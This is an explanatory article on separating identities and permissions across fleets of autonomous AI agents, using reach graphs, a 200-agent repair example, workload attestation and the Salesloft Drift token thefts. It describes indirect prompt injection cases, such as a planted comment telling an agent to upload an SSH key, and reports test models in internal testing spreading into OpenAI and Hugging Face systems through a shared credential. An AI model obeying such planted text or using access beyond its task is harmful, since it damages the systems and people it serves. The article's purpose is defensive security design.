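# Separating Identities and Access in Fleets of Autonomous Software Agents

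## Agent fleets, identities, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is a program that passes a task to a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. Organisations use agents to repair code, respond to alerts and change the settings of live systems. This work requires access to resources such as code repositories, databases and cloud accounts. An organisation with hundreds of agents also runs services that monitor them, install their software and grant them access. Separation of identities and access means dividing access among the agents and these services so that an attacker who gains control of one component does not also gain the rest.

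### Agents and fleets

The 2026 draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, defines an agent as a workload (a running program, in data-centre terms) that alternates between a large language model and a set of tools until it meets a stopping condition. A tool here is any function outside the model that the program can call, such as a search, a file edit, a shell command or a request to another service. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft, which is still a work in progress.

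The loop starts when a user, a scheduled job or another agent gives the program an instruction. The program sends the model that instruction, descriptions of the available tools and any other relevant information. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to call it with. The program makes the call, adds the result to the text gathered so far, and sends it all back to the model. Because the model produces only text and the program holds the network connections and makes the calls, access rules apply to the program, regardless of what the model produces.

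A reviewer can see from an ordinary backup script which database it copies and where the copy goes. The reviewer learns much less from an agent's code, because its central instruction is to call whichever tool the model's output specifies. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running agents on the cluster-management software Kubernetes, Narasimha (2026) traces an agent's behaviour to the model, the prompt and all the content that enters the model's input during a task. Most of that content does not exist yet when the reviewer reads the code. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly write that programmers largely fix the workflows of conventional software in advance, whereas agents' workflows take shape while they run.

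An agent's code limits it to the tools that its program offers, but that limit may be very loose. In the security benchmark *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a single tool, a Bash command line, which the agents used to read repositories, install packages and contact outside servers. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raise the resulting open question of how to give an agent only the permissions its work requires when nobody can fully predict that work at deployment.

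A fleet is a group of agents that one organisation runs from common software and under common administration. Two hundred copies of one repair program are a fleet, even if each copy works on a different fault, but twenty different assistants that employees try out on their own laptops are not. Shared software and administration make a fleet cheap to run, but a weakness in the shared prompt or model is present in every copy.

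In this worked example, a company has 200 software-repair agents. Each agent takes a bug report, reads the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and proposes a change. The company divides the agents into 10 teams of 20 and assigns each team 5 of its 50 code repositories. Team 3, for instance, maintains repositories 11 to 15, and its agents do not need access to the other 45. There are 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible pairings of an agent with a repository, but the agents need only 200 × 5 = 1,000 of them.

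### Names, proofs and rules

An identity is a name that access rules can refer to and that a program or person can prove it holds. Proof is necessary because any program can write "repair-agent-047" at the top of a request, and a name that anyone can claim is useless in an access rule. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, and they treat the identifier as insufficient until the agent can show that it controls it. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity adds that an identifier belongs to a single entity within its context and never passes to another. NIST wrote those definitions with people in mind, but this one also applies to software.

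Shared accounts and model names fail the test for an identity. If all 20 agents of Team 3 log in with one account, they share one identity, and rules and log entries based on that account cannot distinguish agent 047 from agent 048. A model name does not identify an agent either, since all 200 agents may run the same model.

A credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token, proves an identity. A certificate is a signed document that ties a name to a public key, and its holder proves the name by using the matching private key. A token is a signed or secret string, usually with an expiry time, that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. An issuer, such as an identity provider, signs tokens with a secret called a signing key, and other services can check the signature without contacting the issuer again. A static API key, a fixed string that an engineer pastes into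 a settings file, is a weak kind of credential. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using one for agents because it conveys no identity, tends to live for a long time and is awkward to replace.

A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform an action on a resource, such as "Agent 047 may write to repository 12." The statement "Agent 047 is trustworthy" is not a permission because it names neither an action nor a resource.

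Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a web standard on the use of tokens, specifies a different reply for each kind of failure. A service that receives an expired, revoked or malformed token should answer with status code 401 and the error "invalid_token". A service that receives a valid token with insufficient privileges should answer with 403 and "insufficient_scope". If agent 047 requests repository 12 with an expired token, the reply is 401, and a fresh token fixes the problem. If it requests repository 31, which belongs to Team 7, with a fresh token, the reply should be 403, and another token for the same identity and permissions should not change that. An enforcement point is the place outside the model where a service makes these checks and allows or refuses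 the request.

Most tokens work for whoever holds them, because the receiving service examines the token and nothing else about the sender. It typically checks that the signature is good, that the token has not expired and that the issuer made it for this service. A copy stolen from a log file passes the same checks. Jones and Hardt call such a string a bearer token. According to an IETF draft (2026), access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework for granting limited access to web services, are bearer tokens by default. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes an alternative that ties each token to a key pair. The sender must also prove that it has the private key, so a thief cannot use the token alone. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, report that recent incidents at major cloud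 providers have centred on stealing, altering or forging tokens and similar signed statements.

### Compromise without a stolen password

Tying a token to a key does not stop an attacker who can steer the agent that holds the key. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one body of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into text that the model will read, and the model's next outputs follow them. In the indirect form, which matters most for fleets, the attacker never communicates with the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they need only place content where the agent will look, such as a web page, email, document or database record.

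In one of their attacks, Nguyen and colleagues put a comment in a training script telling the agent to upload a private SSH key (a login credential for remote machines). In the repair fleet, an outsider could mislead an agent in a similar way with a bug report. Agent 047 reads the report, finds what looks like a required step, and changes a file in repository 12 that is unrelated to the fault. The enforcement point allows the request because it carries a genuine token for a real identity with permission to write there. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," says Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (November 2026).

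How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to provoke, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Nguyen and colleagues, using different tasks and attacks, found a mean success rate of 19.6% across 19 models, with a range of 3.2% to 41.9%. General ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, only weakly predicted resistance. Newer models do better on at least some tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos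 5 reports the lowest attack success rate of any model up to then on an external prompt injection benchmark.

Even when each attack has a low chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can be high across a fleet. Suppose each of the 200 repair agents reads one hostile text and has a 0.005 probability of being misled, the lowest rate in the competition. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent is misled is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

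Independence is a strong assumption, though. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th. Identical agents reading the same text probably also fail together. The expected number of misled agents is still 200 × 0.005 = 1, but if failures cluster, the harm comes in rarer events that each mislead many agents.

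Harm can also occur without an attacker. Beside four kinds of adversary, Narasimha lists "benign failure", in which the model errs or invents a fact, or an agent's attempted remedy sets off the condition that triggers the remedy again. If an agent deletes a live configuration file because it mistook it for a test copy, the enforcement point receives the same request, with the same valid credential, as it would if a saboteur were directing the agent. It therefore makes sense to use the word "compromise" for any state in which an attacker, a malicious text or the agent's own error determines what a component does. The reach of a compromised identity is everything it can then do, including through other identities that it can obtain or direct.

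### The services around the agents

The **agent runtime** is the process and machine environment in which an agent works, including the code that calls the model and its tools. A repair agent's runtime needs a connection to the model, read and write access to its team's five repositories, somewhere to run tests, and a way to send records of its actions to the log store. Narasimha's design treats the model, the agent process, the content it retrieves and the code it generates as untrusted, and the identity provider and the components that apply the access rules as trusted. On this view, hostile text might cause a runtime to do anything the runtime can do on its own authority.

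A **monitoring service** records and examines what agents do, and may raise an alarm or stop them. In the example, it consists of the log store and the software that analyses the logs. It needs records from all ten teams, because an attack that leaves one odd entry in each team's log may be visible only in the combined record. Kasselman and colleagues require those records to include at least the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause. If the service's job includes stopping agents, it also needs a way to interrupt them, but it does not need to edit the company's source code.

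In the example, the build pipeline is the **deployment service**, the software that builds, approves and installs what the agents run. This includes prompts, models and settings as well as code, since changing a prompt can alter an agent's behavior as much as changing its code. The pipeline must read the source material, store the finished packages and replace the software in all 200 runtimes. Booth and colleagues list software development and deployment among the possible uses of enterprise agents, so an agent may do some of this work itself. An agent that installs other agents' software is part of the deployment service for as long as it has that role.

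An **administrative service** creates identities, grants permissions, issues credentials and holds signing keys. The company's identity provider does this for all 200 agents and the other services. To do so, it needs a register of identities, the power to change access rules and the use of a signing key, but it doesn't need to open any repositories.

These groups are defined by the jobs they do, and often don't match the boundaries between products or companies. In cloud computing, according to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the provider often issues and signs tokens and handles logging for its own infrastructure, while the customer sets access policies, manages application secrets and runs deployment. If the repair company rents its identity provider from a cloud firm and writes the access rules itself, the administrative service spans both organisations and includes both the signing key and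 the staff accounts that can edit those rules.

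## What separation means and how it limits a compromise

In the repair fleet, agent 047 may write to repository 12, but no rule lets it write to repository 31. An attacker who controls agent 047 may still be able to change repository 31 by using the agent to take over another identity that has permission to write there. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that set out many of the field's basic principles, describes the same problem using a user called O'Hara and a file X. Finding out whether O'Hara can get at the file means checking whether the user has access to it, then whether the user can change the list of people with access, then whether the user can change who controls that list, and so on.

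### Reach as a graph

Reach extends this check to every identity in an organisation. Draw a node for each identity, whether it belongs to an agent, a service or a member of staff. Draw an arrow from A to B if whoever controls A can obtain B's credentials, direct B's actions or change B's permissions. Let P(B) be the permissions that the access rules give directly to B, and let R(A) be the set containing A and every node that a path of arrows connects to A, starting from A. The reach of A is the union of the permissions of all those nodes:

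reach(A) = ⋃ P(B), over all B in R(A)

A is separated from a set of permissions when reach(A) contains none of them. Separation works in one direction only. The deployment service has to replace the software in all 200 runtimes, so arrows run from it to every agent, and its reach includes everything the agents may do. Separating the agents from the deployment service means ensuring that no path runs from any agent to it.

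A can direct B's actions by sending B a command, or by editing the code that B runs, the prompt that B's model receives, or a document that the model will read. An arrow marks a possibility regardless of its probability, so a malicious comment that misleads B once in 200 attempts produces the same arrow as a stolen password.

The formula can overstate what an attacker gains. If the pipeline accepts only the instruction "build repository 12 again" from agent 047, the agent cannot use most of the pipeline's permissions, but the union includes them all. The formula can also understate the gain. If an administrator can change agent 047's permissions, the union includes only the agent's current permissions and omits any the administrator could add. A cautious analyst therefore counts the power to grant a permission as the permission itself. In a large organisation there are too many paths to trace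 by hand, so analysts use programs to compute them.

### The repair fleet under four arrangements

The company could give its 200 repair agents one key for the whole fleet, one identity per team, or a new identity for each task, limited to that task's repository. The table compares these choices and adds a case in which task identities have a path to the build pipeline. The last column uses the earlier assumption that each agent has a 0.005 probability of being misled, independently of the others. Four agents work on each repository, and a repository counts as exposed if at least one misled agent can write to it.

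| Arrangement | Identities in use | Repositories within reach of one agent | Expected number of exposed repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the fleet | 1 | 50 | 31.7 |
| One identity per team | 10 | 5 | 4.8 |
| One identity per task | 200 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One identity per task, with a path to the pipeline | 200 | 50 | 31.7 |

The chance that at least one agent is misled is 63% in every row. With a fleet-wide key, one misled agent exposes all 50 repositories, so the expected number exposed is 0.63 × 50, or about 32. With team identities, the chance that a given team has a misled agent is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, and that agent exposes only its team's five repositories.

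The last row results from a common and convenient build setup. Suppose each repository contains a build script, which the pipeline runs under its own identity. The pipeline also has write access to all 50 repositories because it records a version number in each after a build. Agent 047, whose task identity covers only repository 12, adds a line to the build script there. At the next build, the pipeline executes that line, which can change any repository in the company. Agent 047's own permissions have not changed, but there is now an arrow from its task identity to the pipeline, so its reach is 50.

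The company can remove the arrow by barring agents from editing build scripts, or keep the arrow and run each script under an identity that can write only to the script's own repository. Either change brings the reach back to 1, as long as the agent has no other route to the pipeline.

These figures also depend on the agents failing independently. At the opposite extreme, the same hostile text misleads all 200 agents with probability 0.005 and otherwise misleads none. All 50 repositories are then exposed together or not at all, so the expected number exposed is 0.25 under every arrangement. Separate identities stop an attacker who compromises one agent from using the other agents' access, but they do not protect against a weakness that lets the attacker compromise every agent directly.

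### Older principles that resemble separation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, which they meant as warnings of trouble rather than absolute rules. One of them, **least privilege**, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A fleet can satisfy this principle and still lack separation, as the build script shows. Agent 047 needs to edit build scripts because some faults are in them, and the pipeline needs write access to all 50 repositories to record version numbers. Neither has a permission it could do without, yet the agent can reach every repository through the pipeline. A company can also violate least privilege without breaking separation. If agent 047 can read an old test database that it never uses, it has more access than it needs, but it may still have no path to the pipeline or the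 identity provider.

**Separation of privilege** means that a mechanism requires two keys to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to Roger Needham and gave the bank safe-deposit box as an example. Different people or programs must hold the keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open the mechanism. Suppose a release to live systems requires one signature from the pipeline and another from a release manager's account. If one administrator can read the store that holds both signing keys, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can produce both signatures. The union formula needs an amendment for actions that require two identities. Such an action is within the reach of A only if A can get to both identities.

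**Separation of duty** divides a process into steps and gives each step to a different person. David Clark and David Wilson made it one of the two main defences against fraud and error in their 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policies. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

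An engineer who needs both a password and a hardware key to install software meets the two-key rule, but duties are not separated because one person performs the whole process. Duties are separated when one clerk orders goods and another pays the invoice, even if each clerk needs only a password. In the fleet, agent 047 might propose a change and agent 048 approve it. This separates the duties, but an attacker who controls the machine both agents run on can perform both steps.

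A simple list of permissions may not capture separation of duty. Agents 047 and 048 might be allowed to approve each other's changes but not their own. This form of separation is dynamic because what an agent may do depends on what it has already done. Nash and Poland gave a commercial example of such a policy that mechanisms built to the US government's evaluation criteria of the time could not enforce alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced separation of duty but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

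**Network isolation** restricts which machines can exchange data. A company might allow a runtime to connect only to the server that hosts its code. If the runtime holds the fleet-wide key, an attacker can still change all 50 repositories over that connection. An agent with a task identity for repository 12 and unrestricted internet access has a reach of one repository, but it can send that repository's contents anywhere.

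### The argument for separation

Separate identities limit the harm from a compromise if three premises are true: an attacker, malicious text or an error will eventually take control of some component; that component can do no more than its reach allows; and separate identities make its reach smaller.

The prediction that something will go wrong has broad support. Saltzer and Schroeder based their principles on the admission that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. In May 2026 cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

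Better models weaken this premise but don't remove it, because even rare failures add up across a fleet. Attackers can also steal a credential without attacking the model.

Reach limits harm almost by definition, since it includes everything that a compromised identity can do. But reach is hard to determine, because analysts compute it from the arrows they know about, and a software flaw or a forgotten password can add others. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated.

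The number of repositories is also a crude measure of harm. Repository 12 may hold the payment code while the other 49 hold documentation. For a task identity, the number includes only the repositories an attacker can reach at one moment. If an attacker keeps control of agent 047's runtime through a month of tasks, the runtime may receive a credential for each of Team 3's five repositories in turn. The attacker then gets as much access as a team identity would have given, only more slowly.

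Separate identities reduce an agent's reach only when they have different permissions and no paths connect them. If the company gives its agents 200 different names but lets each name write to all 50 repositories, the logs improve, but every agent's reach is still 50 repositories.

### Shared machines, shared services and a shared issuer

Agents with separate identities often run on the same machine, and whoever controls its operating system can usually read the credentials of every program on it. Suppose the 200 agents use team identities and run on ten machines, with 20 agents on each. If each machine hosts a single team, an attacker who takes over one machine can change five repositories. If the scheduling software instead spreads the teams evenly, each machine hosts two agents from every team, and the attacker can change all 50 repositories, even though the access rules are the same.

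Supporting services create similar paths. All 200 agents might download software packages from one internal store. If agents can only read from the store, arrows run from the store to the agents. If any agent can also add or replace packages, arrows run from that agent to the store and on to every agent that installs from it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the machinery that all users depend on, because each shared part is a potential path between users. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test entered systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the spread into administrative services came after access to a credential shared by many workloads, while a narrow credential for a single node did not allow wider reads.

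A single identity provider limits what separation can achieve. It can issue credentials for all 200 agents, so an attacker who steals its signing key can impersonate any of them, however finely the company divides their permissions. The provider therefore needs much stronger protection than the agents. Separation still reduces the harm from compromised agents, which read untrusted text all day. An attacker who misleads agent 047 gets access to one repository under task identities and 50 under a fleet-wide key, provided that the agent has no path to the provider.

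Requiring a new credential for each task makes the fleet more dependent on the provider, because agents cannot work while the provider is offline, as they could with permanent keys. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a central service check identity and permission at every request, which increases this dependence. Such a service can block a compromised agent within seconds, but its failure can stop the whole fleet.

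### The cost of managing more identities

More identities mean more rules, and people make mistakes when they write rules. Suppose 1% of task identities accidentally receive write access to all 50 repositories. An agent chosen at random then has an expected reach of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.5 repositories, compared with 5 under error-free team identities. Team identities would do better on this measure only if the error rate for task identities exceeded 4/49, or about 8%.

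The comparison changes if an attacker can choose a target. If each identity has a 1% chance of mistakenly having access to everything, the chance that at least one does is 87% among 200 task identities and just under 10% among ten team identities. The company can generate all the task rules from one template, which makes isolated mistakes rarer, but an error in the template then affects every agent.

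Such errors also tend to last. People complain when a rule is too narrow and stops an agent's work, but a rule that is too broad lets the work continue, so the error can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, and concluded that protection mechanisms should be small and simple enough to inspect line by line. They also warned that people make errors when they must translate their protection goals into a very different language of rules.

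Practitioners have adopted only part of this advice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of information security, while simplicity had failed to thrive. This is a reason for the repair fleet to prefer few rule patterns and to divide permissions further only where doing so greatly reduces an agent's reach. Moving from a fleet-wide key to team identities removes 45 repositories from an agent's reach and adds nine identities. Moving on to task identities removes at most four more repositories but adds another 190 identities at any one time.

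### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from one software supplier, Salesloft, to take data from many of its customers. Salesloft sells an AI chat agent called Drift that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

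Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page for security notices, summarises the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that hosts source code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, automated jobs that GitHub runs. They then entered Drift's cloud environment, took the tokens for customers' connections and used them to read customers' data. In early September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was not known how the attacker had gained access to the GitHub account.

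In the reach graph, this is a path from the GitHub account to Drift's cloud environment, and from there to the identity each customer had created for Drift. The last step has hundreds of arrows because one environment held the tokens of hundreds of customers. A customer that had given Drift very limited permissions would still have been on the path.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attacker searched the stolen data for further credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had specifically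 connected to Drift, not to others in the same organisations.

Estimates of the number of victims depend on what one counts. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, a count that leaves out any that stayed silent. The network services company Cloudflare (2025) and the security company Palo Alto Networks, in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), both put the number in the hundreds.

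Customers' losses varied with what their tokens allowed. Palo Alto Networks found that the attacker had reached its customer-records platform but none of its products or services. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one email account was exposed through Drift Email. At Cloudflare, the attacker copied the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, but did not get the attached files or enter any other system.

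Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. Each token could have given the attacker access to part of a customer's Cloudflare account. Anyone with permission to read the support cases could therefore have used those customers' identities, even though no access rule granted this. The attacker was evidently looking for this kind of access, since on 9 August they had tested a customer's Cloudflare token and found it invalid. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and saw no suspicious use of them.

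Mandiant verified that Salesloft's main sales application was technically separate from Drift, and found only limited reconnaissance in the sales application's environment. This is only modest evidence that the boundary was strong, because an attacker who already held many customers' tokens had little need to cross it.

Cloudflare now recommends that companies give outside applications the least access they need and accept their connections only from expected network addresses. The address restriction would probably have stopped the logins Cloudflare recorded, which came from addresses that Salesloft lists as malicious. The restriction would have been less reliable against an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's cloud environment.

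Salesloft's response shows an advantage of controlling credentials centrally. The company replaced the client keys it managed for OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. The agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with fewer privileges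 manipulates a trusted program into acting for them.

The agencies first recommend that developers make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. "Principal" is Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entity that receives permissions and to which actions can be traced. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, protect badly or share among several agents. They want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it.

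The agencies ask organisations to give each agent only the permissions its task requires, limited to exact resources, operations and periods. Temporary credentials that expire when the job ends should replace permanent secrets, and any extra rights for part of a task should end with that part. Agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. The agencies also recommend checking permission at each request, because an agent that relies on a decision made at start-up may keep acting after the reason for that decision no longer applies.

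Most of these measures reduce the permissions at a node or make its credentials harder to steal and reuse, while others remove arrows. The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and would require every delegation of authority to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. They advise organisations to place high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to logs. They also suggest dividing work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with human approval for high-stakes actions.

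The recommendation to give agents reputation scores, and to trust them less after unusual behaviour, limits the reach of a compromise less than the rules on minimum permissions do. Those rules apply from the start, whereas an agent with a perfect record keeps all its permissions until its first harmful action, which may itself cause serious damage.

Even with these measures, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. On a plain reading, this advice rules out a fleet that changes live payment code, even if each agent can reach only one repository.

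## The identity and credentials of a running agent

If each agent is to be a distinct principal, as the Five Eyes agencies advise, the company has to decide what counts as one agent. It could give one identity to the repair program as a product, or a separate identity to each team, running copy or task. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether the data that identifies an agent should last only as long as a task or stay fixed, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

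### Product, team, running copy or task

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that "the agent's identity" can refer to: the trained model, the configured agent (its prompt, tools and settings), the workload (the running program), and the authority that a person or organisation delegates to the agent. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once.

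The workload, or running process, is the best starting point for access rules because a compromise by hostile text begins there. When agent 047 reads a malicious bug report, the attacker gains control of one process. The model's weights and the stored prompt do not change, and the other 199 processes have not read the report.

The table below compares the four choices. It assumes that each copy restarts once a day and completes 12 tasks a day.

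| One identity for each | Identities in use | Agents sharing each identity | Repositories each identity needs | New identities per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Team | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Running copy | 200 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Task | 200 | 1 | 1 | 2,400 |

A running copy needs access to all five of its team's repositories because its next bug could be in any of them. Moving from team identities to copy identities therefore doesn't change which repositories a copy can access, but it makes actions much easier to trace. If a harmful change to repository 12 appears under Team 3's identity, investigators have 20 agents to examine, and revoking the identity stops all 20. With copy identities, the log identifies one agent, and the company can stop that agent alone. A task identity also shows which bug report the agent was working on, so investigators can quickly find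 the text that may have misled it.

Task identities take more work to manage because there are so many of them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, says the risks of AI agents include identities that outlive their agents and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If the company creates 2,400 identities a day and its clean-up job misses 1% of them, 8,760 unused identities accumulate in a year. They do little harm if their credentials expire, but they still clutter the registry the company uses to spot agents that should not exist.

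One compromise is to give each running copy its own name and limit its token to the task. When agent 047 takes on a bug in repository 12, it receives a token that records the task number and allows writes only to that repository. This fits the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who want an identifier to stay the same for the life of the workload while tokens specify what the workload may do. The company needs only ten rules, one per team, because each copy's name can include its team.

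The copy's access is limited to one repository only if the issuer gets the name of the task's repository from a source other than the runtime, such as the software that assigns tasks. If the issuer relies on the runtime for the name, an attacker who controls agent 047 can request a token for each of Team 3's repositories in turn. Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not cover how to translate tasks into permissions, so the company has to design this step itself.

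### Twenty identical copies

Team 3's 20 agents have the same code, prompt and model, so a cryptographic fingerprint of their software cannot distinguish them. The platform can, because it started each one separately and tracks which container (an isolated environment for a program) each process runs in. They should count as 20 agents, since an attacker can control one without controlling the others.

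That answer depends on a real boundary between the copies. If a single process runs all 20 agent loops, whoever controls the process can read all 20 keys. Separate names would then help investigators during normal operation but would not contain an attack. For access rules, such a process is one agent that can do everything any of the 20 loops may do.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can run many instances of it, and that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. An attacker who copies agent 047's files and private key to another machine can run a second agent 047, and the log will record both as one agent. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in protected hardware where it is available. A security chip can use a key without releasing it, so a copy on another machine cannot prove that it is agent 047.

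### A model replaced mid-task

Suppose agent 047 starts a task at 10:00 with one model, and at 10:20 its runtime switches to another because the first is overloaded. The process, task and permissions are unchanged, and giving the agent a new name would split the record of the task in two. But the company may have approved the agent's access after testing the old model, and models differ widely in how often hostile text misleads them. Kantara calls this problem "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

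The company can keep the name and record the model as an attribute in the credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, describes an ordinary workload identity extended with fields for the agent's model, provider and version. A rule for the payment repository could then admit only agents that run an approved model.

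The switch must also trigger a new credential, because a 15-minute token issued at 10:19 would otherwise describe the old model until 10:34. If the switch requires a restart, the new process should receive a new copy identity, and the task number can link the two records.

The attribute is only as reliable as whoever supplies it. When an outside company runs the model, the platform can see which model name the runtime requests but not which weights the provider serves under that name. The provider could change the weights without the credential changing.

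### Issuing an identity without a stored secret

An issuer must verify that it is giving agent 047's credential to agent 047. If the agent proves its identity with a password from its settings file, a thief who takes the password can use it to get the credential. **Attestation** replaces the password with evidence from the platform that started the agent. Kasselman and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, including measurements of the software, its settings and the machine it runs on, as well as statements from protected hardware. They would accept one piece of evidence where the risk is low and require several independent pieces where it is high.

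SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for naming workloads and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that puts those standards into practice. On the Kubernetes cluster that runs the repair fleet, SPIRE would issue a certificate as follows:

1. Kubernetes starts agent 047's container, which holds the repair program but no password or key.
2. A SPIRE helper program runs on the same machine. It has already proved to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider signed.
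3. The runtime connects to the helper and asks for an identity, without stating a name. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and asks Kubernetes which container the process belongs to.
4. The helper compares the answers with entries that an administrator registered earlier. One entry might give Team 3's name to any process that runs the repair program under Team 3's account.
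5. The helper creates a key pair, and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the name. The runtime receives the certificate and the private key.
6. The certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

The runtime can now connect to the repository server using mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. It is a two-way version of the check that web browsers make on websites.

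Every process that matches the entry in step 4 receives the same name, so this entry creates a team identity. To give each copy its own name, the company can have software register a new entry as each container starts, with the container's unique number in the name. In either case, anyone who can start a container that matches an entry can obtain that entry's identity. The reach graph therefore gains an arrow from the deployment service to every identity that its containers can obtain.

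Some services accept tokens instead of certificates. For these services, the runtime requests a token that names a single service as its audience, such as the repository server, and every other service should refuse it. This limits the harm if a recipient is compromised. An attacker who takes over the log store can collect the tokens that agents send there, but the repository server will reject them because they name the log store as their audience.

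Kubernetes also has a simpler built-in mechanism, the **service account**, which is a named account for programs. Kubernetes can place a signed token for the account in a file inside the container. The engineer chooses the token's audience and its lifetime, which defaults to one hour. Kubernetes replaces the token after 80% of that lifetime.

If all 20 agents of Team 3 share a service account, each token still includes the name of its pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes starts as a unit. A service that logs the pod name can therefore trace an action to one copy of the agent. If an engineer forgets to choose an account, Kubernetes assigns a default one, which can leave many unrelated programs with the same identity. The token is a bearer token, so anyone who reads the file can use it until it expires.

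Attestation shows where a process came from, but not whether hostile text has since taken control of it. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates the container but does not guarantee what the process will do next. If a bug report misleads agent 047, the agent's next credential renewal still succeeds because its program, machine and account match those the administrator registered.

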